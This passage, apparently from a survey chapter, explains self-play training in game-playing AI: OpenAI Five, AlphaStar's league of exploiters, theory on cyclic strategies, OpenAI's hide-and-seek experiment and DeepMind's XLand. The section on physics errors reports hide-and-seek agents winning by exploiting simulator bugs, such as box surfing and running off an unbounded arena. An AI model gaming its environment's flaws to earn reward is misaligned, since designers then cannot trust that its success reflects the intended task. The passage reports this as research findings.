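A second training run showed that Dota 2 still rewarded greater skill than OpenAI Five had reached. The engineers trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation, won over 98% of its games against the final version, and was still improving when the engineers stopped training it. The original network had levelled off at a lower skill level after more than twenty changes to its design and to the game.

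The learning method missed some improvements too. While debugging, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered network won about 55% of games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training missed this change because it raised the win rate without changing the reward much.

Rerun also got worse for a time because of one item, the Divine Rapier. This powerful sword drops when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. The agents' rating against the reference programs fell as they started using the sword and rose again when the engineers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the sword made rewards too erratic for the network to predict.

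### How people beat it

In 2017, OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one Dota beat one of the world's best players. TechCentral reports that within days, amateurs were beating it with tactics that people rarely used against each other. At The International in 2018, the professional teams trapped OpenAI Five's heroes in situations they couldn't escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*. The Wire noted that the heroes tended to stay together even when they should have split up to cover the map.

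Berner and colleagues had seen this habit in training. Five heroes moving as a group won fights and quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The engineers tried assigning heroes to random areas and penalising them for leaving, though a later test suggested this made little difference.

After the match against OG, OpenAI let anyone play the program online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) and lost 42 games to 29 of the 3,193 teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the fighting had started. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%.

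GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win. However, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team won ten in a row. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along a different route from the program's heroes. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to damage buildings and get away. They also killed the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany an attack, because buildings are much harder to damage without them nearby. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the program wasn't learning during the event, so a method that worked once could work again.

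OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against hand-programmed bots. But the average team played only two or three games, and nobody trained a program to attack OpenAI Five, as Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo. The ten straight wins are better evidence about exploitability than the 99.4% win rate.

OpenAI Five's ability carried over to playing on a team with people, even though it had trained only with copies of itself. Adding heroes was harder. OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes, and it reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new ones. But it wasn't improving fast enough to reach a professional level before the match with OG.

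### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player collects resources, builds a base and raises an army to destroy the opponent's base. Strategies can form a cycle in which an early attack beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, strong defences beat an early attack, and growth beats a player who spent too much on defences. The game has three races, each with its own units and buildings.

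DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues then trained it for 44 days in a league where twelve agents learned at the same time (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Every so often, a frozen copy of one agent joined the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end there were almost 900 of these copies. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) summarises who played whom.

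| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | After adding a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Itself and all frozen players | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents | Starts again from the imitation of human play |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players | Sometimes starts again |

Only the main agents were meant to play well against every opponent. A main exploiter was trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter was trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter only had to beat the agents it trained against, even if any competent human player could beat it.

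A main agent played 35% of its games against itself and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against former main exploiters and against old versions of the main agents that it had started losing to. The league chose frozen opponents by difficulty. If *x* is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^k.

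If *k* = 2 and the agent beats its three possible opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets the easiest opponent in 1% of these games and the hardest in 71%. A main exploiter that won less than 20% of its games against the current main agents played their older versions instead, because it would have learned little from losing so often.

Smaller experiments, using one map and one race, tested which parts of the league mattered. Agents trained by plain self-play earned high ratings but lost to their own earlier versions more often than agents that also trained against frozen players did. The main fault of plain self-play here was therefore forgetting, which would have been hard to detect from ratings alone. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the whole league harder to exploit.

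AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's official servers, with all three of the game's races. Its ratings with them were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, and it ranked above 99.8% of human players. The best professionals were still ahead of it when its training ended, so it could still have gained from greater skill.

Running a league takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller version, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. A faithful copy of AlphaStar's method failed at that scale, and the team had to add new types of league members to produce an agent that could compete with expert players. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

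### Why specialists help a generalist

Balduzzi and colleagues showed that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let *s(v)* be the average payoff of strategy *v* against all the strategies, including itself. The payoff to *v* against *w* is then

s(v) − s(w) + c(v, w),

where the first two terms are the difference in general strength. The last term is whatever remains, and for each strategy it averages to zero over all opponents.

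Suppose A beats B by 0.5 on average, B beats C by 0.5, and A beats C by 0.1. The average payoffs are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, counting a payoff of 0 for each agent against itself. If only general strength mattered, A would beat B by 0.2, B would beat C by 0.2, and A would beat C by 0.4. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves a ring, in which A gains 0.3 against B, B gains 0.3 against C, and C gains 0.3 against A. Here the ring is too weak to change who wins. If each gain were 0.5 instead of 0.3, C would beat A by 0.1, although A would still have the highest average and C the lowest.

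Training against a pool of opponents can separate these two parts, but training against the latest opponent can't, because a new version may win through greater strength or only through a favourable match-up. For example, a game might have nine strategies on three levels. The lowest level is a ring of five, numbered 1 to 5, in which each strategy beats the two before it, so 3 beats 2 and 1, and 1 beats 5 and 4. On the next level are X, Y and Z, which beat all five and play rock-paper-scissors among themselves: Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z. On the top level is T, which beats everything else.

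Suppose a learner keeps a pool of strategies, always adds the weakest strategy that beats every member, and drops the oldest. With a pool of one or two, it can go round the bottom ring forever. If the pool holds strategies 1 and 2, for example, the learner can add 3, which beats both, and drop 1. It can then add 4, then 5, and so on back to 1.

When a pool of three holds strategies 1, 2 and 3, the learner has to move up, because each strategy in the bottom ring beats only two others. Suppose it adds X and drops 1. The next strategy has to beat X, so the learner adds Y and drops 2. The pool is now 3, X and Y. Z loses to X, so only T can beat all three. A pool as large as the level is always enough to make the learner move up, because no strategy on a level can beat every strategy on it.

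This only works if the members of the pool differ. Three copies of strategy 1 are no better than one. If a main agent's earlier versions all play in much the same style, even a large archive of them may lack the styles that would force the agent to improve. Exploiters can supply those missing styles. Strategy 3 loses to 4 and 5 and would be a poor final player, but including it in the pool rules out answers that only beat 1 and 2. The attacker that beats KataGo could have served the same purpose if it had been available during KataGo's training.

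Czarnecki and colleagues extend the argument to games without such clean levels. They find the Nash equilibrium over all the strategies, put every strategy played in it into the first group, remove those strategies and repeat on the rest. In the nine-strategy game, the first group is T, the second is X, Y and Z, and the third is the ring of five. They prove that if a pool contains a whole group, any strategy that beats every member of the pool belongs to a higher group.

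### Ways to grow the pool

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. At each step, a player uses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. A learner playing rock-paper-scissors against its own history might start with rock and then choose paper. Its history is then half rock and half paper, so the best response is paper again. Once it has played paper twice, scissors does equally well, and the learner then switches to scissors for a while. It keeps cycling through the three moves, but each run makes up a shrinking share of the history, so the average approaches a third of each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

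OpenAI Five trained partly against older versions of itself, which Berner and colleagues point out resembles fictitious play. However, the program they finally used was the latest version, not an average of all the versions. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing the latest version would be a serious mistake.

A second method, double oracle, starts with a pool of one strategy and adds the best response to it. It then finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to strategies in the pool, adds the best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. If it starts with rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium among all three is to play each a third of the time, which no strategy beats, so the process stops.

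Nobody can calculate an exact best response in StarCraft. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which uses reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) to find an approximate best response at each step. The designer chooses the mixture of opponents to train against. PSRO is ordinary self-play if the mixture contains only the latest opponent, a form of fictitious play if all past opponents have equal shares, and approximates double oracle if the mixture is the pool's equilibrium. AlphaStar's league belongs to the same family, but it chooses opponents by how hard they are to beat and adds exploiters to look for new opponents.

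In theory, these methods can't cycle forever if each best response is exact, but in practice the learner may miss a strategy that beats the pool, which makes the process look finished when it isn't. AlphaStar's researchers reduced this risk by restarting exploiters from human play, giving each one a new chance to find a different strategy.

### How many cycles a game contains

A pool of agents has to cover the styles of play at its current skill level, so the size it needs depends on how many styles there are. Czarnecki and colleagues describe games as a "spinning top", with most styles at middling skill. They calculate a lower limit on the number of styles in that region from how much information two players can exchange through their moves before either loses the chance to win.

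In noughts and crosses, each player can signal 5.58 bits. Two to the power of 5.58 is a little under 48, so each player can announce one of 47 identities, enough for any 47-by-47 pattern of wins and losses. In Go, each player gets half the board and can fill its 180 points in any order. That gives 180 factorial sequences, or more than 1,000 bits, enough for the cycle of 2^1000 strategies. In a ten-minute game of StarCraft or Dota, players can signal with tiny movements 60 times a second, which adds up to 36,000 bits.

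Players who are trying to win don't use such codes, so we can't infer much from these numbers about how many styles a learner will meet. For a more realistic test, Czarnecki and colleagues took about 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several small games, including some that tried to lose. A simulated learner started with a pool of the weakest programs, then kept replacing the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the pool on average. With small pools, the learner went in circles in every game. With pools above a certain size, it reached the strongest programs in almost all the experiments. In an artificial game with only a cyclic part, no pool size helped.

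This theory predicts that in the middle of the spinning top, a more skilful player does better on average but may still lose to a weaker one with the right style. Further up, fewer styles remain and skill increasingly decides the result. The returns to intelligence end at the equilibrium, but the theory doesn't predict how far up that is. Rerun's 98% win rate against the final version of OpenAI Five suggests that in Dota the equilibrium was well beyond anything OpenAI Five had reached.

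Czarnecki and colleagues also expect programs that start with human knowledge to need less variety in their pool of opponents, because they start at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles of play. Yet AlphaStar started from human play and used an elaborate league, while OpenAI Five started from random play and had only an archive of its old versions. Czarnecki and colleagues say that varied environments can serve the same purpose as varied opponents, and this may have helped OpenAI Five. Its engineers drew teams at random from 17 heroes, which allows 6,188 line-ups per side, and also varied the items and starting conditions. Or OpenAI Five may have needed exploiters after all, and they would have taught it to deal with invisible attackers before the public found that weakness.

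### Does AlphaStar fit the theory?

Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in nine games, including StarCraft. They had no representative sample of ways to play StarCraft, so they used the players from AlphaStar's league, and they warn that the shape partly reflects how those players were trained. The earliest players look as if they were trying to lose, because every later player had trained to beat them. Many of the cycles appeared when the exploiters joined the league.

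Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, compared games by drawing each as a network with arrows from losing strategies to winning ones. Hex, Connect Four and noughts and crosses came out close together, as the theory would suggest. The AlphaStar league was in a different group, along with artificial games in which general strength mixes with random match-ups. In that group, the number of cycles a player belongs to correlates strongly with its strength. In a spinning top, the number of cycles should instead rise with strength at first and then fall.

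They also looked at 888 of the league's players in detail. The weakest came from early in training, most of the specialised exploiters formed a group of their own, and the main agents were generally stronger than the league exploiters. The strongest players included a series of steadily better ones, but also one outlier that clearly beat several of these groups.

StarCraft itself may still be a spinning top. DeepMind trained the league's players to win, so their results don't show what the rest of the game looks like. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this sampling problem with Go, where seven versions of AlphaGo had no cycles but a broader sample of programs on a 3×3 board had many. The argument for using varied opponents still holds, because it requires only that cycles exist. The prediction that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies is less secure for StarCraft than for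 small board games.

### Strategy games since then

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in 2019. In 2025 and 2026, some of the notable progress in games with hidden information came from much cheaper programs, such as Sokota and colleagues' Stratego player and Straka and colleagues' Generals.io program. The Generals.io program used ordinary self-play without a league. But Generals.io has far fewer kinds of decision than StarCraft, so AlphaStar may still have needed its exploiters.

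Self-play can fail at the very beginning. On a full-size Generals.io board, a player that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general. Two such players are evenly matched, but they win so rarely that they have almost nothing to learn from. The agent in *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* avoided this by first imitating people. Its developers downloaded 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 between strong players, with about 9 million moves. OpenAI solved the same problem in Dota with rewards for intermediate successes, and AlphaStar also started from human games. In each case, playing an equal opponent became useful only after people had supplied a way to start winning.

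## Hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world

Professional designers had filled Dota and StarCraft with units, items and abilities before any program learned to play them. A simpler contest makes it easier to tell how much complexity comes from the competition itself. The example people cite most often is a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI published in 2019. Its agents learned to build shelters, use ramps to climb into them and, eventually, exploit errors in the simulated physics.

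### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which Sutskever co-wrote, was the experiment's main forerunner. It repeated his argument that equally skilled rivals always provide the right level of difficulty. The team tested the argument on simulated bodies, as Sims had done with his evolved creatures. One body was a humanoid with 17 powered joints, and the other had four legs and eight powered joints. Pairs of agents raced past each other to opposite goals, tried to block each other's way, wrestled in a ring, or took and defended penalty kicks. An agent usually gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing.

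A body that moves at random almost never wins, so for the first 10–15% of training the agents also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward. If *s* is the reward for the basics at a given step and *R* is the reward for the result, the agent received

αs + (1 − α)R

at the last step of a game and αs at every earlier step, with α shrinking steadily to zero.

The humanoids learned to block with a raised arm and to duck under one. A wrestler at the edge of the ring stepped aside when its opponent charged, and a kicker feinted left and right before shooting. None of these moves was rewarded directly. When Bansal and colleagues kept rewarding basic skills throughout training, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre, and they lost clearly to wrestlers trained mostly on winning.

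When agents trained against their opponent's latest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, as happened when predators and prey disengaged in experiments in the 1990s. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better. To find out how far back to choose opponents from, Bansal and colleagues trained four wrestlers of each body type and had them fight one another.

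| Opponents met in training | Humanoid's average win rate | Four-legged body's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of all versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

The best choice of opponents depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents learned nothing from fighting the earliest humanoids because those fell over without being touched, while a four-legged body that flails at random is still a challenge in a small ring.

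After very long training, agents also overfitted to their opponents: they beat the kind they knew but did badly against agents from a separate training run. Training three humanoid wrestlers as a pool produced a clearly better fighter than training one alone. Pooling made little difference for the four-legged body, perhaps because separate runs produced much the same style.

Bansal and colleagues also tested one case of transfer. They put a humanoid wrestler alone in the ring and pushed it with gusts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest gusts it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestler's skill carried over, but a gust is much like a shove from an opponent. An agent trained alone to keep its balance would also have been a fairer comparison than one trained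 to walk.

### The rules of the game

Bowen Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI used the same physics simulator for hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a square arena. It had immovable rooms that varied from game to game, and loose boxes, ramps and walls that any agent could push or lock in place. Each agent received the positions of objects and other agents rather than images, and only for those in front of it and in its line of sight.

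A game lasted 240 moves. The seekers could not move for the first 96, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena, and nobody earned points during this phase. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per move if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area, but they earned none for touching a box or a ramp.

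The agents learned by self-play, using the same algorithm and computing infrastructure as OpenAI Five. Each acted on its own observations and memory, so teammates had to coordinate without a shared plan. By the time the last new strategy appeared, the agents had played 458 million games, totaling about 110 billion moves.

### Six stages

The strategies appeared in a definite order. The numbers of games in the table come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

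| Stage | New strategy | Side it helped | Games played by then | Games since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Both | Early in training | – |
| 2 | Building shelters | Hiders | 25 million | – |
| 3 | Using ramps | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| 4 | Locking the ramps away | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| 5 | "Box surfing" | Seekers | Almost 390 million | About 280 million |
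| 6 | Locking the boxes | Hiders | 458 million | About 70 million |

In the second stage, hiders used the preparation phase to push boxes and walls into a shelter and lock them there. Seekers could do nothing about this until they learned to push a ramp against the shelter, run up it and jump in. The hiders responded by fetching the ramps before the seekers could move, then either locking them at the far edge of the arena or taking them inside the shelter.

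Seekers could still climb a locked ramp, however. In the fifth stage, they moved a box next to one, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box, which was too high to climb from the ground. They then rode the box across the arena and looked down into the shelter. In the last stage, the hiders locked the boxes too, so the seekers could no longer ride them.

This is the clearest example of an autocurriculum of the cases so far. The ramp had been in the arena from the first game, but climbing it gave seekers little advantage until hiders had built something to climb into. The strategies also didn't cycle, because each one countered the previous one without bringing back an older problem.

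The hiders and seekers were less evenly matched than they appear from the list of stages. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the seekers played about 280 million games, or around 60% of the whole period, without finding a new counter to the hiders' strategy. They evidently still won often enough to keep learning, perhaps because hiding was difficult in some arrangements of the arena.

Progress also depended on batch size, the amount of experience a network learns from at each update. OpenAI found that with batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the games allotted to them. With batches of 32,000 or more, they did. Larger batches made training much faster but only slightly reduced the number of games needed. The game and the opponents were the same in each case, so an arms race can stall just because the agents can't learn from a weak signal.

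A smaller arena seems to shorten the sequence of strategies. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages in a version with two hiders, one seeker, one room, one box and one ramp. This suggests that more objects allow more strategies, though the agents in this version could also see everything and learned by a different method.

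To find out whether competition was necessary, OpenAI placed agents in the same world without opponents and rewarded them more for reaching states they had rarely visited. The agents moved the boxes around when the state included only box positions, and handled objects even less purposefully when it included everything a hide-and-seek agent perceives. OpenAI concludes that competition will remain the better source of useful skills as environments grow. The researchers judged the agents' behavior by watching it, and shelters look purposeful to people partly because people know what hiding is. But the comparison shows that access to boxes and ramps was not enough to make agents build anything with them.

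### Errors in the physics

Box surfing is impossible in the real world, since someone standing on a box can't drag it along. It worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground.

The agents found several other errors of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, describes an early version in which the arena had no boundary. Hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers and ran backwards forever, so they always won. The researchers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. Hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. The OpenAI post and Tech Monitor both report that seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves into the air.

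These discoveries support Sutskever's view in one respect, because the agents found possibilities that the designers didn't know existed. They also weaken the experiment as evidence about the physical world, because the last two of the six stages depend on one programming error. With correct physics, the published sequence would have ended with the locked ramps, after 110 million games, unless the seekers had found a different reply. The endless-running trick, by contrast, was a winning strategy with no counter, and it would have ended the arms race almost at the start if the researchers hadn't changed the rules.

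### Why there was no seventh stage

OpenAI reports no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the boxes, possibly because the game had run out of useful moves. Once every ramp and box is locked and the shelter is closed, the seekers have nothing left to climb or push. A hider team that is never seen earns the maximum of 144 points. If hiders could reach this score in every arena, greater intelligence would have brought them no further benefit, and the seekers would have had no wins to learn from.

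Alternatively, the researchers may have stopped too early. According to Quanta Magazine, they suspected after the fourth stage that the agents had finished finding new strategies, but about 280 million games later box surfing surprised them. Waiting that long after the sixth stage would have meant continuing to about 740 million games. A period without new strategies is therefore poor evidence of a limit in this game.

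Reward doesn't show whether the agents are still improving, because the game is zero-sum and both teams can get better without either earning more. OpenAI adds that even a rising Elo rating doesn't show whether the agents have learned something new or improved an old skill.

The first explanation seems more likely for this arena, because it contained only a few kinds of object and agents could do only two things with them. If so, the limit came from the game, and we can infer little from it about competition in a richer one. Quanta Magazine quotes Danny Lange of the games company Unity, who saw nothing to prevent tool use from becoming increasingly complex. No experiment has shown this, and an arena in which agents can make new objects would test it more directly than a longer run in the old one.

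### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside hide-and-seek. They designed five tasks in the same simulated world and trained three kinds of agent on each. One had played hide-and-seek, one had been rewarded for novelty, and one started from scratch. If competition builds general ability, the hide-and-seek agents should learn fastest and perform best by the end of training.

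| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in place, watch boxes disappear to the left or right, and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
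| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes to marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the agent that started from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result weakens the claim most. These agents had built shelters in millions of games, but when they had to build one around a cylinder, they did no better than an agent that had never seen a box. OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek did not "drastically improve performance or convergence time" on the tests.

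The researchers explain this by arguing that the learned skills are entangled. In hide-and-seek, an agent moves a box when the seekers are frozen, a doorway is open and its teammates are nearby. The game doesn't require the network to store "move a box to a chosen place" separately from those circumstances, so the skill and the cues for using it may depend on the same connections. Training on a new task can change those connections and damage the skill before the agent can reuse it. People sometimes learn this way too, as when someone can type a door code but can't say the digits aloud.

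Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains in three of the tasks came from what the network had learned about perceiving and tracking objects, which is useful in any task with boxes. To reuse a whole skill, such as building, the agent would have had to separate it from the game, and it never needed to do that to win at hide-and-seek.

This matters for Sutskever's claim because it means competition can produce a complicated skill that isn't general. In Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or enables them to solve problems they have never seen. On these tests, the agents look much more like niche specialists. Baker himself said they were very far from anything he would call intelligent.

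However, the tests don't settle how well skills transfer, because they measured learning from a small amount of new practice and would miss an ability that took longer to adapt. OpenAI also expects skills to become more reusable when agents need them in more varied situations. Training across many randomised worlds is a way to test that prediction. The wrestlers' resistance to wind shows that a skill can carry over when the new task calls for almost the same behaviour.

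### Later versions

Several teams have returned to hide-and-seek since 2019, but none of the versions described here went beyond the original six stages. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly, which made ramps useless, and hiders protected themselves by blocking windows and doors. The hiders learned first to run away and then to build forts. Kamal and colleagues also count the third stage as replicated because seekers learned to rise or dip through open windows, but they did this by flying, without a tool.

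Their hiders also had much more help. They earned a reward for each opening they closed and practised on four levels of increasing difficulty. In a comparison over 3.3 million steps, hiders that trained without the levels learned only to run away. The seekers' reward fell steeply when they met hiders that could build forts, and Kamal and colleagues report no counter-strategy. This arms race therefore stopped at the second stage, which the hiders had reached with human guidance.

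Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps instead of the original 25 million. But the original figure is in games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps in total. The true gap is far larger than they claim, though much of it probably comes from the direct reward for closing doors.

*AgentGarten* (October 2026) is a version of the game that uses a pretrained AI model instead of untrained networks. One hider prepares the arena, then one seeker takes its turn. Both see the world only through generated video and act by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews its own attempts and writes down lessons for the next round, so the model learns through its notes while the network stays the same. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10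 (within 50 games).

The researchers warn that this is not a fair comparison with the 2019 agents, which had to learn from nothing what a wall or a ramp does. A pretrained model has already learned that ramps are for climbing, and its training data may include accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which is widely described online. It still had to learn to carry out such plans from what it could see. One seeker, for instance, jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

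Competition may also have contributed less here than in the original experiment. The same routine of playing and taking notes improved results in four other worlds, most of which had no opponent. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. An agent driving a loader in a quarry went from 30 points out of 100 to 91, although it scored nothing in the second round. Each round in these worlds was a single game, so luck could explain part of the improvement. *AgentGarten* does not report agents locking ramps or reaching any later stage of the original sequence, so it doesn't show whether rivals that start with human knowledge would take the arms race further or only reach the same stages sooner.

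## Agents trained across many randomised worlds

The hide-and-seek agents ran out of new strategies in an arena with only a few kinds of object, and what they had learned helped little with other tasks. One possible remedy is to change the goals, landscape and opponents from one match to the next, so that a trick that works in one arena is of little use and an agent has to learn something more general. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated world that generates enormous numbers of small games.

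### How XLand makes a game

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, where every task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Software builds the world from tiles of different heights, connects them with ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts. Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds.

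Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the opponent, using "and" and "or". A match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns a point for every step on which its goal is true. Each player can see its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own score. If each goal has three alternatives with three conditions each, there are more than 10^37 different two-player games.

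These games range from pure contests to pure cooperation. Stooke and colleagues define a game's competitiveness by taking the combinations of true and false conditions that reward at least one player and calculating the fraction that don't reward everyone. Suppose one player is rewarded for holding a yellow sphere and the other for standing near a yellow pyramid. Three of the four combinations reward at least one player, and two of those three reward only one, so the competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0.

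### Choosing tasks and opponents

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. Before training on a task, the agent and a player that acted at random each tried it ten times. With one possible set of thresholds, a task was used for training only if the agent beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten tries, the agent never scored above 450, and the random player averaged less than 5.

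The thresholds changed during training too. DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, DeepMind replaced the worse agent with a copy of the better one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

DeepMind trained five generations of such populations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. In the first two generations, an agent earned a reward for achieving its goal and then another for undoing it, which encouraged it to explore what it could change in the world.

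The pool of other players started with one that stood still and one that acted at random. The best agent of each generation then joined the pool, so the fifth generation met only six other players. This pool was small compared with AlphaStar's league, but the agents still met many kinds of behaviour because the same player behaves quite differently when its goal changes.

The filter kept opponents matched to the agent by rejecting tasks in which they were too weak or too strong for the agent to learn much. This differs from the matching Sutskever described, because no agent trained against its current self. From the third generation on, the tasks that passed the filter became more competitive and the opponents in them stronger, although nobody had programmed the filter to prefer such tasks.

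### Progress without a single score

An average over all tasks would mostly reflect the tasks that offer many points, and it could hide complete failure on the rest. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided an agent's score for each goal by the best result that any mixture of known agents could guarantee. They then sorted these scores from worst to best and compared agents at each percentile up to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

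For example, suppose agent A scores 0%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100% on five games, and agent B scores 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. A has the higher average, 60% against 50%, but neither counts as better because B is ahead at the lowest percentiles and A at the median. An agent that scores nothing on most games can't make up for it by excelling at the rest.

The standard for measuring agents changed during training, because each new generation could raise the best known result. For the final test, Stooke and colleagues used a fixed set of 11,746 tasks kept out of training, with seven fixed opponents.

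| Best agent of | Tasks with any reward | Score at the 10th percentile | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

A score above 100% means that the agent did better than the best mixture of reference agents. All the tasks in which the final agent earned nothing were also impossible for people, and most of them required the opponent to hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Reward on a single step out of 900 counts as earning something, so the percentile scores are better evidence. The agent's lead over the reference agents was largest in the more competitive games.

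### What carried over to new games

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. They took 13 versions of the final generation, saved during its training, and had every version play every other at hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and could still beat earlier ones. The versions had never trained against each other or on hide-and-seek. However, they had played many games in which one player had to see another, so hide-and-seek was fairly similar to what they already knew.

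In one task, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up. This may have been less deliberate than it looks, since Stooke and colleagues suspect the agent had just learned to move objects around when it was stuck.

The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in succession. In another task it had to bridge a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't get out, probably because no world in its training had contained a place without an exit. It also failed to lead an opponent to a particular floor, even though the opponent was following it everywhere. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres, it never deliberately picked up the colour that countered its opponent's, but stole the opponent's sphere instead.

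The researchers trained the agent for another 30 minutes on each of some of the hand-designed tasks, and it learned to lead the opponent that was following it to the right floor. Its average score rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. An agent that started from scratch reached 9% with the same amount of practice and earned nothing on most of the tasks. The trained agent transferred its skills much better than the hide-and-seek agents did in their tests, although the new tasks had the same objects, controls and kinds of goal as the training games.

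Competition may not be the cause of this. When Stooke and colleagues replaced the filter with a random choice of tasks, the score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%. Every version in this comparison kept a varied pool of opponents, and the filter selected worlds and goals as well as opponents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The fifth generation also did better than a fourth generation that trained for just as long, but either its new opponent or its fresh start from imitation could explain the lead.

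### AdA, which had no rivals

Agents in XLand's successor improved without opponents, which partly answers the question. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called AdA that was trained mainly on single-player tasks. A second version also played with a partner who shared its goal.

The main addition was a set of rules about how objects combine. For example, if a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. Some rules were hidden from the agent, and others destroyed objects it needed. The agent got several tries at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could discover the rules by experiment without any change to its network.

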